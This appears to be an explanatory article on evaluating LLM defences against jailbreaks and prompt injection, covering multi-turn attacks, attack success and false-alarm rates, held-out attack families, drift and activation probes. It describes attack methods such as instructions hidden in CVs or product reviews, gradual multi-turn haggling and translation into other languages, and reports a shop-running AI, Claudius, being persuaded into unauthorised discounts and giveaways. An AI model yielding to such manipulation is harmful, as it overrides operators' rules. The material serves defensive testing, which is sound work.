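# Testing LLM Defences Against Unseen and Changing Attacks

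## LLM defences, multi-turn attacks and what a robustness test measures

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Companies build chat assistants, customer-service bots and software agents on these models and give them rules, such as not helping with weapons, not selling below cost and not revealing other people's email. Some users and outsiders try to get the system to break these rules using only carefully chosen text. A defence is anything a developer adds to the system, or trains into it, to stop them. A robustness test measures how often attackers succeed despite the defence. These tests are easy to run, but their results are hard to interpret, mostly because the attacks usually come from collections the defence's builders already knew, while real attackers change their methods.

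### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

In a jailbreak, the person typing is the attacker. The US standards body NIST (2025) uses the word for a user's attempt to get round restrictions on a model's output, such as its refusal to answer dangerous requests. In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually someone else, who plants text where the model will read it. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's tool that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply because it receives the recruiter's instruction and the CV as one stream of text with no enforced boundary between them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish the two attacks by saying that a jailbreak defeats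 the wishes of the model's designer, while a prompt injection defeats those of its user.

*SoK*, a survey of injection techniques (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), instead defines a jailbreak by its goal (content that the model's training taught it to refuse) and an injection by its mechanism (text that overrides a trusted instruction). Under these definitions, one attack can be both, and a customer who persuades a support bot to recommend a competitor has carried out an injection without any third party. For a tester, the label matters less than what the attacker can see and do. Someone who hides an instruction in a CV typically gets one attempt and sees no reply, whereas a chat user reads each answer before choosing the next message, so multi-turn attacks come mostly from users.

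### The main kinds of defence

Prompting is the defence that requires the fewest resources. The developer writes warnings into the system prompt, the text that precedes every conversation, or marks off untrusted text so that the model treats it as data, not instructions. One variant, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text in case that text has diverted the model from it.

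Safety training changes the model itself. Developers train it further on example attacks paired with the behaviour they want, usually a refusal, and hope it will respond the same way to attacks that weren't in the examples.

Filters defend a model without changing it. A separate classifier checks the incoming message, the outgoing reply or both, and the system replaces whatever it flags with a stock refusal. Many of these classifiers are small and take little compute to run, and developers can add one to a model they did not build.

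Some monitors keep a memory of earlier turns and score the conversation as it develops. *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) turns each message into a list of numbers and feeds the lists one by one into a recurrent neural network, whose internal state carries over from one step to the next. *SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses explicit rules. It checks each turn for 15 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the user has set up a harmful objective or the assistant has supplied procedural detail, and raises an alarm when the facts match one of ten forbidden patterns. Six of the patterns span neighbouring turns. Every pattern requires the assistant to have given something of substance, so the user's behaviour alone cannot raise an alarm.

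Developers can also limit the damage a fooled model can do, for example by denying it access to sensitive tools while it processes a stranger's email. David C trusts that approach more than any attempt to block malicious text.

### An attack spread over a conversation

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a framework for comparing multi-turn attacks, describe such an attack in a few symbols. Call the target $M$ and the attacker's goal $x$. At turn $t$ the attacker sends a message $q_t$, and the target replies

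$$r_t = M(q_t \mid H_{t-1}),$$

where the history $H_{t-1}$ is the list of all earlier messages and replies, $(q_1, r_1), \ldots, (q_{t-1}, r_{t-1})$. The new pair joins the history and the next turn begins. After the last turn, $T$, a judge (a person, a rule or another model) compares the history with the goal and returns a verdict $E(H_T, x)$, which in the simplest case is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

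The model's reply depends on the history as well as the message, so a model that refuses a request at turn one may comply with it at turn ten. The attacker can use the history too. Some attack methods use messages written entirely beforehand, while others generate each message after seeing the last reply, and many retry a failed turn or start a new conversation. A campaign is therefore a more sensible unit to count than a single message. A campaign is one goal pursued against one target under a stated budget of turns, retries, restarts, queries and computing power.

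For example, a kitchenware shop's bot might be allowed to give at most 10% off without a manager's approval. A customer wants a kettle at 40% off. A blunt request fails, so the customer spreads the attempt over ten messages. The first few ask about the kettle's capacity and warranty. The customer then mentions a dented box and asks whether the shop ever reduces damaged stock, and the bot correctly answers that staff sometimes do. Next, the customer mentions years of loyal custom and a helpful assistant on an earlier visit. The ninth message asks the bot only to calculate the kettle's price at 40% off, and the tenth accepts that price. If the bot confirms the order, the attack has succeeded, and the judge can verify this from the till record alone.

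Anthropic put a model it called Claudius in charge of a small office shop. In June 2025, the company reported that staff had persuaded Claudius over Slack to hand out many discount codes. Claudius also gave away some items, including a tungsten cube.

Message ten, in which a customer accepts a quoted price, looks ordinary to a filter that checks one message at a time. The evidence that something is wrong is in the previous nine messages, which the filter never processes together. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) defines this failure by three conditions: the session as a whole violates the policy; every turn, scored alone by some function $g$, stays below the filter's threshold, so that $\max_i g(t_i) < \tau$; and some other function, which also takes the earlier turns into account, exceeds its own threshold. The third condition is easy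 to meet in theory, since a function that simply encoded the right answers would meet it, but building a function that works is hard. Lowering $\tau$ enough to stop message ten would also stop every other customer who agrees to a price.

Albrethsen and colleagues measured the gap on 210 multi-turn jailbreaks and 800 harmless conversations. Their monitor caught 83% of the attacks, against 42% for Llama Guard 4, a widely used open model for moderation, and 11% for Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield. The direction of the gap is believable, but its size deserves some suspicion, partly because the researchers work for a company that sells such monitoring. The attacks also had a median of seven turns and the harmless conversations four, so a detector could have gained something from length alone. Mishra and colleagues found an extreme case in CoSafe, a set of conversations for safety testing, where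 every gradual attack had three user turns and every comparison conversation had one, so counting turns separated them perfectly.

### Attack success rate and false alarm rate

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of campaigns run that the judge marks as successes. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless conversations in the test that the defence blocks or flags.

Published figures measure different things. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang and colleagues) reports the percentage of 159 harmful behaviours that the attacker elicits within the budget. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) counts the malicious conversations in which at least one harmful reply reaches the user. Against the same target, an attacker with five fresh starts per behaviour will usually look stronger on the first measure than on the second.

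Suppose the kitchenware shop tests its bot with 200 attack campaigns and 1,000 conversations with ordinary customers. A bot that refuses every request gives away no discounts, so its ASR is 0%, but it also refuses every ordinary customer, so its false alarm rate is 100%. A bot with no defences has a false alarm rate of 0% and an ASR that depends on how capable the attackers are. A third bot flips a coin at the start of each conversation and refuses everything on tails. It halves the ASR of the undefended bot, at a false alarm rate of 50%, without detecting any attacks. A defence's ASR therefore means little unless the defence does better than random refusal at the same false alarm rate.

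*Conf-Guard* is a method for choosing the threshold at which a monitor ends a conversation. It comes with a proof that, under certain assumptions, the average share of attacks that get through will not exceed a limit the developer sets in advance. Zhang and colleagues point out that a monitor that ends every conversation before it starts trivially satisfies this guarantee. They therefore set each detector's threshold so that it halts 5% of harmless conversations, then compare the attack success rate (ASR) against each detector.

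Some of their results make sense only when both rates are considered together. They ran GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model, as a detector with fixed instructions. It let through 28.1% of the attacks in a dataset based on human-written attacks and 72.6% in a simulated one, but it also stopped 13.5% of the harmless conversations in the first dataset and none in the second. Giving a detector more of the conversation does not always help. With false alarms held at 5%, giving Llama Guard 3 the earlier turns as well as the current one raised the ASR on the simulated dataset from 47.6% to 73.1%, although it lowered the ASR slightly on a human-written set. Albrethsen and colleagues saw something similar with Llama Guard 4, which did worse with the full conversation than with the last five turns.

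Even a 5% false alarm rate is high. A service with 100,000 conversations a day, 100 of them attacks, would halt about 5,000 harmless ones to stop at most 100 attacks. The measured rate also depends on which harmless conversations are tested. If the shop tests only customers who ask about opening hours, it won't learn how it treats an honest customer with a dented box. Mishra and colleagues therefore pair their attack conversations with harmless ones on the same topics and of the same length.

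### What a low attack success rate can mean

Suppose a new defence lets through 2% of the attacks in a public collection, with few false alarms. It may be robust, and do about as well against attacks that nobody has tried yet. It may instead have memorised the collection, or something very similar, during training. The attacker in the test could also have been too weak to challenge any defence.

Guardrails may have memorised the public prompts used to test them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares common public prompts with new ones.

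Qwen3Guard-8B, an open moderation model, correctly classified 91.0% of 1,300 prompts from published datasets, the highest score in the comparison, but only 33.8% of 145 prompts written for the study. The new prompts also had professional framing that obscured their purpose, whereas the public ones were openly harmful, so part of the drop may be due to harder prompts rather than the model having memorised the public ones.

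There is stronger evidence that weak attackers lower the measured ASR. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero ASRs in their original tests, using methods tuned to each defence and plenty of computing power. The ASR rose above 90% for most of them. For Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, it rose from 2% on a fixed set of attacks to 96% under the tuned attacks. The attacker's budget matters even without such tuning. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang and colleagues found that limits on turns, retries and restarts changed which attack method ranked first. A judge that overlooks successful attacks will also lower the measured ASR.

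A single ASR is not enough to distinguish these readings, so testers need to vary the test. If the defence has memorised its attacks, the ASR should jump when it is tested on an attack family (a group of attacks that share a mechanism) that was not used to build it, even with the same budget. If the attacker was weak, the ASR should rise with more retries, or with an attacker who studies the defence first. If the defence is robust, the ASR should rise little in either case. Defences with mathematical guarantees still need such tests. The guarantee in *Conf-Guard* assumes that future attacks come from the same pool as those used to set the threshold. When Zhang and colleagues set the threshold on some attack strategies and tested on others, the guarantee held in most cases but not all.

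Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a follow-up published in December, shows the same ambiguity. Discounts fell by about 80% after the company gave Claudius, the AI running the shop, an AI manager, but Anthropic doubted that the manager had contributed much. It attributed the drop partly to better prompts and partly to customers, who had tired of pressing for discounts, largely because they had moved on to other tricks. Anthropic had added no special guard against jailbreaks, and when it then handed the shop over to *Wall Street Journal* reporters, they found their own ways to get things for free.

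## What makes an attack unseen, and what counts as drift

An attack is unseen only in relation to a particular defence. Gradual haggling over a kettle is unseen for a monitor trained only on blunt requests, but not for one trained on such conversations. An attack also counts as seen if a developer used it to set an alarm threshold or rewrote a system prompt after reading about it. Unseen attacks range from a changed sentence to a trick nobody has thought of, so testers need to say how new their attacks are.

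### A ladder of novelty

Suppose the kitchenware shop has trained its monitor on the ten-message haggle. Later attacks could differ from it in five ways, listed roughly from the nearest to the furthest:

1. A new wording. The customer wants a toaster and phrases everything differently, but each message does the same job as before.
2. A new template. A rival shop's lower price replaces the dented box and the loyal custom. The mechanism, small concessions that lead to a large one, stays the same.
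3. A new combination of known parts. The customer haggles gradually while pretending to be a manager, and the training data contains each trick only on its own.
4. A new family. Someone plants an instruction in a product review that the bot reads when it answers questions about kettles.
5. An attack designed against this defence. The attacker learns by trial which conversations the monitor ends and searches for one that it misses.

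A monitor that stops reworded haggling has learned more than specific sentences. It may still depend on the story, and only testing it on new templates would show that. If it stops those attacks too, the shop has some evidence that it detects haggling itself, which is one attack mechanism among many.

A combination of attacks can succeed even when the defence stops each one alone. For example, a defence might pair a filter that decodes disguised text but checks only the latest message with a monitor that follows the whole conversation but can't read disguised text. The filter catches disguised requests and the monitor catches haggling over several messages, but haggling in disguised text gets past both. Stopping combinations is weak evidence that a defence will stop a new family of attacks, because every part of a combination was familiar.

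An attack designed against the defence differs from the other kinds in how the attacker found it, and its only new element may be one well-chosen detail. Good results on a fixed set of attacks are very weak evidence that a defence will stop such an attack, as Nasr and colleagues showed with their tuned attacks. It is somewhat safer to predict results on easier attacks from results on harder ones. If a capable attacker with a generous budget fails, simple rewordings will probably fail too, provided the attacker's search included them. This ordering by difficulty is only rough, since a clever rewording can beat a defence that stops a clumsy attack from a new family.

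### Unforeseen attacks on image classifiers

The term "unforeseen attack" comes from image recognition. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, used it for an attack that the defence's designer does not know about and that leaves the image's true label unchanged. An altered picture of a dog, for instance, must still look like a dog to a person. One of their examples was online advertisers, who alter pixels to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads.

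The usual defence was adversarial training, in which developers attack their own training images and teach the classifier the right answers. Most researchers trained against attacks that change each pixel by at most a small amount, then tested with the same attacks. Kang and colleagues instead assembled six other attacks, including simulated fog, simulated snow and elastic warping, and asked developers to keep them for testing. They scored a model $M$ against an attack $A$ at six strengths $\varepsilon_1, \ldots, \varepsilon_6$:

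$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k, M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)}.$$

The score is the model's total accuracy across several strengths of an attack, expressed as a percentage of the total best accuracy that a standard model reached after training against that same attack. A score of 100 means the model did as well without training on the attack as the standard model did with it. Several strengths are needed because results from weak attacks can mislead. One model looked robust to mild warping but failed under strong warping.

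Raising the pixel limit in training from 4 to 16 improved the score against the same pixel attack from 72.1 to 89.1, but lowered the average over the six unforeseen attacks from 42.3 to 37.5. A model with no adversarial training averaged 14.0, so training at either limit helped, but the larger limit brought further gains only against the known attack. Accuracy on unaltered images also fell, from 83.9% to 74.5%, which may explain some of the loss. Developers of language model defences can likewise see ASR fall on the training attacks and miss a rise on others.

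*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) formally defines an unforeseen attacker. A threat model assigns to each input $x$ the set of altered versions that an attacker can produce. The developer trains against a source threat model $S$, while the real attacker uses a target threat model $T$. The attacker is foreseen if $T(x)$ lies inside $S(x)$, and unforeseen if $T(x)$ contains everything in $S(x)$ and more.

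Let $L_T(f)$ be the expected loss of a classifier $f$ when the attacker always picks the worst version in $T(x)$, define $L_S(f)$ likewise, and let $\hat{L}_S(f)$ be the loss that the developer measures on the training sample. Then

$$L_T(f) - \hat{L}_S(f) = \big[L_T(f) - L_S(f)\big] + \big[L_S(f) - \hat{L}_S(f)\big].$$

The first bracket is how much worse the defence does when the attacker is stronger than expected, and more examples of the known attacks may not shrink it at all. The second bracket is sampling error, which normally shrinks with more examples.

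Dai and colleagues bound that cost by looking at the features $h(x)$, the numbers a network computes before its final classification step. They define the variation $V(h, T)$ as the largest distance between the features of two versions of the same input, averaged over inputs. If the loss and the final step can change only at limited rates, $\rho$ and $\sigma$, then

$$L_T(f) - L_S(f) \le \rho\,\sigma\,V(h, T).$$

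An unforeseen attack does little damage if it barely changes the features. But a developer who doesn't know $T$ can't compute the variation $V(h, T)$, and must assume that some function of the variation under known attacks bounds it. Such a bound need not exist. A developer who trained on no attacks measures zero variation, whatever the features, and learns nothing about $T$. Dai and colleagues proved that a bound exists for certain linear features, left the question open for neural networks, and warned that the bound can be loose. When they penalised variation during training, one image model's accuracy against a union of attacks rose from 2.5% to 12.6%, which is still poor, and its accuracy on unaltered images fell by about ten percentage points.

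The two definitions lead to different tests. Under the formal definition, an unforeseen attacker has all the old methods plus new ones, so it can never do worse than a foreseen attacker. A test that runs only a held-out attack family fits the looser 2019 definition. Its attack success rate (ASR) can be lower than the ASR on known attacks just because the held-out family is weak.

### Drift in the traffic a defence faces

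Drift is a property of the whole stream of conversations, not of one attack. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines it as a difference between the joint distributions $p_t(X, y)$ at two points in time. For a conversation monitor, $x$ is a conversation and $y$ is its label, attack or harmless. Since $p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, drift can come from a change in which conversations arrive, $p(x)$, or in the rule that labels them, $p(y \mid x)$. Statisticians often call a change in $p(x)$ "virtual" drift and a change in $p(y \mid x)$ "real" drift, the second of which is recorded in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022). The names are misleading, because virtual drift can also make a monitor perform worse.

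*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured drift in real jailbreaks. It assumes that $p(x)$ and $p(y)$ change while $p(y \mid x)$ stays fixed, so a prompt that was a jailbreak in March is still one in June. That is reasonable for requests for weapons, but less so for the shop. If head office authorises the bot to take 40% off damaged stock, the same kettle conversation is no longer an attack. The assumption also fails if $y$ means "would succeed against the target", because then any update to the target can change the labels.

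Drift can occur without unseen attacks. Suppose a defence lets through 2% of attacks from one family and 30% from another. If the first family makes up 90% of attacks, the overall ASR is $0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 30\% = 4.8\%$. If attacks then split evenly between the two families, the ASR rises to 16%, although the defence and both families are unchanged. Conversely, a new attack that only one attacker tries barely changes the distribution of attacks.

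The speed of drift affects what a developer can do about it. Sudden drift might follow a forum post that shares a working trick with thousands of people overnight. In gradual drift, the old and new mixes of attacks overlap for a while as the new one slowly replaces the old. Some researchers also distinguish incremental drift, in which the attacks themselves change through many small steps. In recurring drift, an earlier pattern returns, as might happen when attackers go back to an old trick after developers have dropped it from the training data. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) distinguishes recurring from gradual drift by the interval before the earlier pattern reappears. Piet and colleagues found that a detector could keep up with slow drift by retraining on its own labels, but not with completely novel attacks, because it would have to recognise them already to label them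 correctly.

Attack drift is easy to confuse with conversation drift, the gradual movement of a single conversation towards a harmful aim. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) gave three open models two fixed harmful requests and had a second copy of each model play a persistent user. The mix of attacks never changed, but replies became less safe as the conversations went on. Across the six pairings of model and request, 85–100% of first replies were safe, compared with 38–61% of sixth replies and 15–44% of fifty-first replies.

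Salmani and Lewis ran the same safety classifier over the simulated user's messages to check whether the user had become more aggressive. Later in the conversations, the share of messages it rated safe stayed near or above half, while the assistant's replies kept getting worse. This suggests that the accumulated history caused the decline, but it isn't conclusive, because a message that looks harmless to a classifier can still pursue a harmful aim indirectly.

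A change in the target can also look like attack drift. If the shop replaces the model behind its bot, the ASR may jump even though customers behave as they did before. Harmless traffic changes too. A January sale brings many honest customers asking about discounts, and the false alarm rate rises without any new attacks. If the attacks, the model and the harmless traffic have all changed by June, a tester who compares January's figures with June's can't tell which change mattered. Running January's attackers and harmless conversations against the June system would separate the effect of the new model from the effects of the changed traffic.

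### Three hard cases

Translating a known attack can do more than change its wording. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) tested the same requests and attacks in ten languages. With GPT-4o as the target, plain harmful requests drew unsafe replies 4% of the time in English and 8% in Bengali. When wrapped in an attack prompt optimised for that model, they succeeded 15% of the time in English and 82% in Bengali. This translation behaved like a combination of language and attack, since neither had much effect alone. On Qwen2.5-14B, plain requests succeeded 2% of the time in English and 39.5% in Swahili. The language had a large effect without an attack prompt, so a tester could fairly treat this translation as a separate attack family.

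English is not always the safest language. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested 61 model configurations in ten languages, and 22 of the configurations failed most often in English. Their statistical model estimates separate effects for the target's general robustness, the difficulty of the prompt, the difficulty of the language, and any remaining mismatch between a particular prompt and a language. When they withheld an entire language, the statistical model still ranked a safe reply above an unsafe one 87.5% of the time, compared with 94.0% in their main validation. A new language is therefore partly predictable from the others, so it is not wholly unseen.

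Stretching a known attack from 5 turns to 50 is harder to classify. If the extra turns are padding, the mechanism has not changed, but the defence may still fail. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid short harmful passages in neutral Wikipedia text and tested 15 guardrail configurations on the result. On average, the share of harmful samples caught fell by about 50 percentage points as the text grew from roughly 250 words to 32,000. Most of the loss came from dilution rather than length, since padding with neutral text cut detection from 76% to 25%, while filling the same space with copies of the harmful passage cut it only from 85% to 68%.

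A padded attack is best described as a member of a known family that falls outside the tested range of lengths. If the extra turns serve a new purpose, such as building trust or pushing the early messages out of the monitor's memory, the attack has gained a second mechanism. A rise in the share of 50-turn campaigns is attack drift, and each of those campaigns also has more turns in which conversation drift can occur.

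A combination of two known attacks belongs on the ladder's third step by definition, but testers often can't identify its parts. For this reason, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) do not treat attack names as mutually exclusive in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*. In their example, an attacker plants an instruction in a document, hides it with unusual characters, and uses it both to extract the system prompt and to trigger a tool. One tester could classify this as a planted instruction and another as disguised text, and they would then disagree about whether the attack's family was new to the defence.

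### Families depend on a taxonomy

Whether an attack family counts as new depends on how attacks are classified. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang group them by the stage of a system's life at which they occur, from data collection to maintenance. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) group them by mechanism and by the attacker's aim, on a much larger scale.

Iyer and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks started with 932 papers from 2023 to mid-2026. They used a language model to extract 6,366 mentions of attacks, then merged these into 2,521 groups and sorted them into a tree with 507 end points, or leaves. On review, they dropped 161 groups as out of scope or not attacks. Only 401 leaves contain an attack from the papers. The researchers added the other 106 as placeholders for attacks they considered possible. A language model also did 95% of the sorting.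 People who checked 200 of its decisions agreed with 92%, which is good but still leaves a fair number of attacks on the wrong leaf.

They then placed the leaves in a 24-cell grid of four aims (getting round safety training, hijacking tools, stealing information, disrupting service) by six techniques, each defined by the layer of defence it gets past. HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests and attacks, covers four cells, all under the aim of getting round safety training. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test agents against planted instructions, both cover the same two other cells. Three further benchmarks add no new cells, so the six public benchmarks together cover 6 of the 24, and none tests service disruption.

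The 25% figure depends on the grid. Coverage is about 80% when counted by leaves, because the benchmarks test the areas that researchers study most. The sorting is also imprecise. The grid has no leaf for stealing information through planted instructions, although InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test this. Those attacks were presumably placed under tool hijacking. The grid also doesn't separate attacks by number of turns. It groups multi-turn attacks with role-play and other forms of deception, so anyone testing conversation monitors would need to divide them further.

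The well-known attack GCG appears under 29 names in 376 papers, so a tester who separates families by name could put it in both the training set and the test set. Sixty leaves each hold ten or more different techniques, so two attacks on the same leaf may have little in common. By Iyer and colleagues' count, only about 18% of newly reported attacks add something new to the tree, which suggests that most attacks published as new are variants of known ones.

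Even a careful taxonomy may not match what happens inside a model. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) measured how one type of jailbreak shifts a model's internal activations, then subtracted that shift while the model processed other types. This stopped many previously successful attacks that looked quite different, far more than subtracting a random shift of the same size did. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion, because classifiers trained on some attacks' activations often failed to predict whether others would succeed. The results are compatible if jailbreaks share a component but differ in what makes them succeed. Two attack families could then look similar to a defence that reads activations even if their text has little in common.

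### Can anyone test against an unknown attack?

An ASR of 5% on held-out attack families is not an estimate of next year's ASR, because testers can only run attacks that somebody already knows, and they can't draw a random sample from attacks that don't exist yet. A sceptic might say that none of this tests what matters.

Any held-out family is only a proxy for the unknown one, so the tester has to argue how far it lies from everything the developers used. Because families with different names can still be similar, the argument should show that they share no source, template or generating tool, and explain why a defence that had learned one mechanism would gain little against the other. A simple detector trained on the same data offers a useful check, since a family that it catches easily was probably not far away. Testing at several distances also helps. If the ASR climbs steadily from new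 wordings to new templates to new families, there is little reason to expect it to stop climbing for attacks outside the tester's collection.

Failure on a held-out family proves that a gap exists, but success supports a wider claim only if something connects the tested attacks to the untested ones, much as the 2022 bound needs a cap that links known and unknown variation. *CREST* (2025), a guardrail meant to cover 100 languages, makes such a connection explicit by grouping similar languages into clusters and training on 13 languages, one or two from each cluster. Good results on a language left out of training would support a claim about others in its cluster. Testing how the guardrail performs on a language unlike any it was trained on would require leaving out a whole cluster.

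## Holding out whole types of attack

A tester can simulate an unknown attack by having the developers build the defence without using one known family of attacks, then attacking it with that family. Repeating this for each family shows which ones the defence can stop even when it was built without them.

### The procedure

1. Sort the attacks into $K$ families. Reserve some harmful goals and some harmless conversations for testing only.
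2. Pick one family and remove it from everything that shapes the defence, including training data, settings, system prompts and the alarm threshold.
3. Train and tune the defence on the other $K-1$ families and the unreserved harmless conversations.
4. Freeze the defence and its threshold.
5. Attack with the removed family, using the reserved goals, and run the reserved harmless conversations through the same frozen defence.
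6. Restore the family, remove the next one and start again with an untrained defence.

Each round is called a fold. A tester who adjusts the threshold after step 5 uses information that no developer would have about a new attack, so the fold no longer counts as unseen.

Two extra measurements make each fold easier to interpret. One is the attack success rate (ASR) with no defence, which shows whether the family was dangerous to begin with. The other is the ASR after training with the family included, which shows how well the defence could have done. Suppose the kitchenware shop gets these results:

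| Family | No defence | Family in training | Family held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual haggling | 60% | 3% | 8% |
| Claiming to be a manager | 50% | 2% | 5% |
| Instruction planted in a review | 40% | 4% | 36% |
| Disguised text | 4% | 1% | 2% |

The average held-out ASR is about 13%, but the shop should plan around the worst fold, 36%, because customers who discover that planted instructions work will keep using them. The defence can learn to stop planted instructions, since their ASR falls to 4% when it has seen examples of them, but it doesn't learn this from the other families. The 2% ASR for disguised text is almost no evidence that the defence works, because the undefended bot already stopped 96% of those attacks. With few campaigns per family, the worst fold may also be the worst only by chance.

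Each of the $K$ folds tests a different defence, and the shop will probably deploy yet another, trained on all the attack families. The results are therefore evidence about the method of building defences more than about the defence the shop deploys.

### What to hold out

A common alternative is to reserve a random tenth of the examples for testing. Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, compared this with holding out whole attack types, using 5,441 synthetic prompts and a small text classifier. The classifier's accuracy was 100% with a random split, but fell to 75.5% when Akhi held out encoded text, instructions split into pieces, and attacks in other languages.

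Even the 75.5% score overstates how well the classifier works, because attacks made up 66% of the held-out test set and a classifier that flagged everything would have scored 66%. In a repeat of the experiment, the trained classifier caught only 18% of the encoded attacks. This weakness did not show up with the random split, partly because 70% of that split's test prompts started with the same 50 characters as a training prompt.

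Testers can hold out many things besides attack types, and each choice removes a different shortcut:

| Held out | Shortcut removed | What training and test may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Single examples | Memory of exact prompts | Templates, sources and mechanisms |
| A dataset | One collection's formatting and style | The same family, from another collection |
| An attack family | Familiarity with its mechanism | Goals, generator and writing style |
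| An attack generator | Habits of one program, model or group of writers | Mechanisms and goals |
| A harm category | Words and topics tied to one kind of harm | Mechanisms and phrasing |
| A language | Its vocabulary and script | Mechanisms, goals and related languages |
| A range of lengths | Typical turn counts | Mechanisms, goals and generator |

A defence can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a monitor that has learned the phrases one attacker model often uses will do well on a held-out attack family written by the same model. Small samples are also a problem. Akhi had only eight attacks and eight harmless prompts in other languages, far too few to measure how well the classifier handles a new language.

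### Eighteen datasets, held out one at a time

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) held out datasets on a much larger scale. Fomin, who works for the security company Zenity, combined 18 public datasets into about 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious. The attacks include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, planted instructions and attempts to extract a password.

Fomin's detectors are linear probes. While an LLM processes a prompt, it computes thousands of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability that the prompt is malicious.

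Fomin first ran five-fold cross-validation, which shuffles all the samples into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. Fomin then held out each dataset in turn, training on the rest and testing on the one held out. Two password datasets used the same system prompt, so Fomin merged them, leaving 17 folds.

The measure was AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one. On Llama-3.1-8B, AUC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 with datasets held out, so the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. The drop did not appear on the official test sets, where AUC was 0.997. Compared with cross-validation, holding out datasets lowered AUC by 8.0 percentage points on Gemma-3-27B, 8.4 on Llama, 15.4 on Qwen-3.5-4B and 16.5 on Qwen-3.5-2B.

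Some of this gap may come from how Fomin calculated it. The held-out AUC pools scores from 17 separately trained probes, and a score of 0.7 from one may not mean the same as 0.7 from another. But accuracy at a fixed threshold fell too. On the merged password dataset, accuracy was 99.5% when the probe had trained on other samples from that source and 79.4% when it had not. For the six datasets with official test sets, the drop ranged from 1.2 to 25.4 percentage points, though the two accuracies for each dataset were measured on different samples.

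The results for individual datasets also varied with the model. The probe on Llama caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a held-out set of instructions planted in tool outputs, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

Testers also need to hold out whole datasets of harmless text, or they can miss false alarms on unfamiliar data. When the training data included emails from Enron, the probe wrongly flagged about 1% of the Enron test emails. With the Enron dataset held out, it wrongly flagged 17%.

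The gap may arise because the probes recognise datasets instead of attacks. Six datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so knowing the source often reveals whether a prompt is malicious. Fomin trained another classifier to identify the source dataset, and it was right 96.6% of the time. This shows that the shortcut was available, but not that the probes used it. The gap was still 12.5 points on five datasets that mix malicious and harmless prompts. Datasets also contain different attacks, so part of the gap may come from unfamiliar attack mechanisms rather than unfamiliar formatting.

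Fomin also tried seven standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on their training sources. The best raised held-out accuracy by 0.7 points. Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset lowered accuracy by 1.75 points, while removing random directions had almost no effect. Information about the source seems to overlap with information about the attack, which makes it hard to remove on its own.

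Accuracy on plain harmful requests fell further, from 71.1% when Fomin held out one dataset at a time to 44.6% when the whole category was held out. With only AdvBench held out, the probe could still learn from HarmBench, a similar dataset. Accuracy on jailbreaks barely changed, from 70.8% to 69.8%. With one dataset held out at a time, the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench, so a single figure for "harmful requests" would not accurately describe either dataset.

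### A score for dependence on one dataset

To find features that depend on a particular dataset, Fomin defined a retention score. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, first rewrites the activations as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given prompt. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. Let $w_j$ be the weight of feature $j$ in a probe trained on all the datasets, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight when dataset $i$ is missing. The retention score is

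$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

Suppose there are three datasets, A, B and C, and two features, each with a weight of 0.80. The first feature responds to commands to ignore earlier instructions. Its weight is 0.72 without A, 0.80 without B and 0.88 without C, so the ratios are 0.90, 1.00 and 1.10, and $r_j = 0.90$. The second responds to email subject lines. Its weights are 0.76, 0.84 and 0.08, so the ratios are 0.95, 1.05 and 0.10, and $r_j = 0.10$. Almost all of its weight depends on C, perhaps because C consists of malicious emails.

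Fomin limited the ratios to between 0 and 2 and called a feature a shortcut if its score was below 0.5. By that rule, 14 (28%) of the 50 features with the largest weights on Llama were shortcuts, compared with 44% on Gemma. The exact share means little, because Llama's figure falls to 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and rises to 56% with a cut-off of 0.7.

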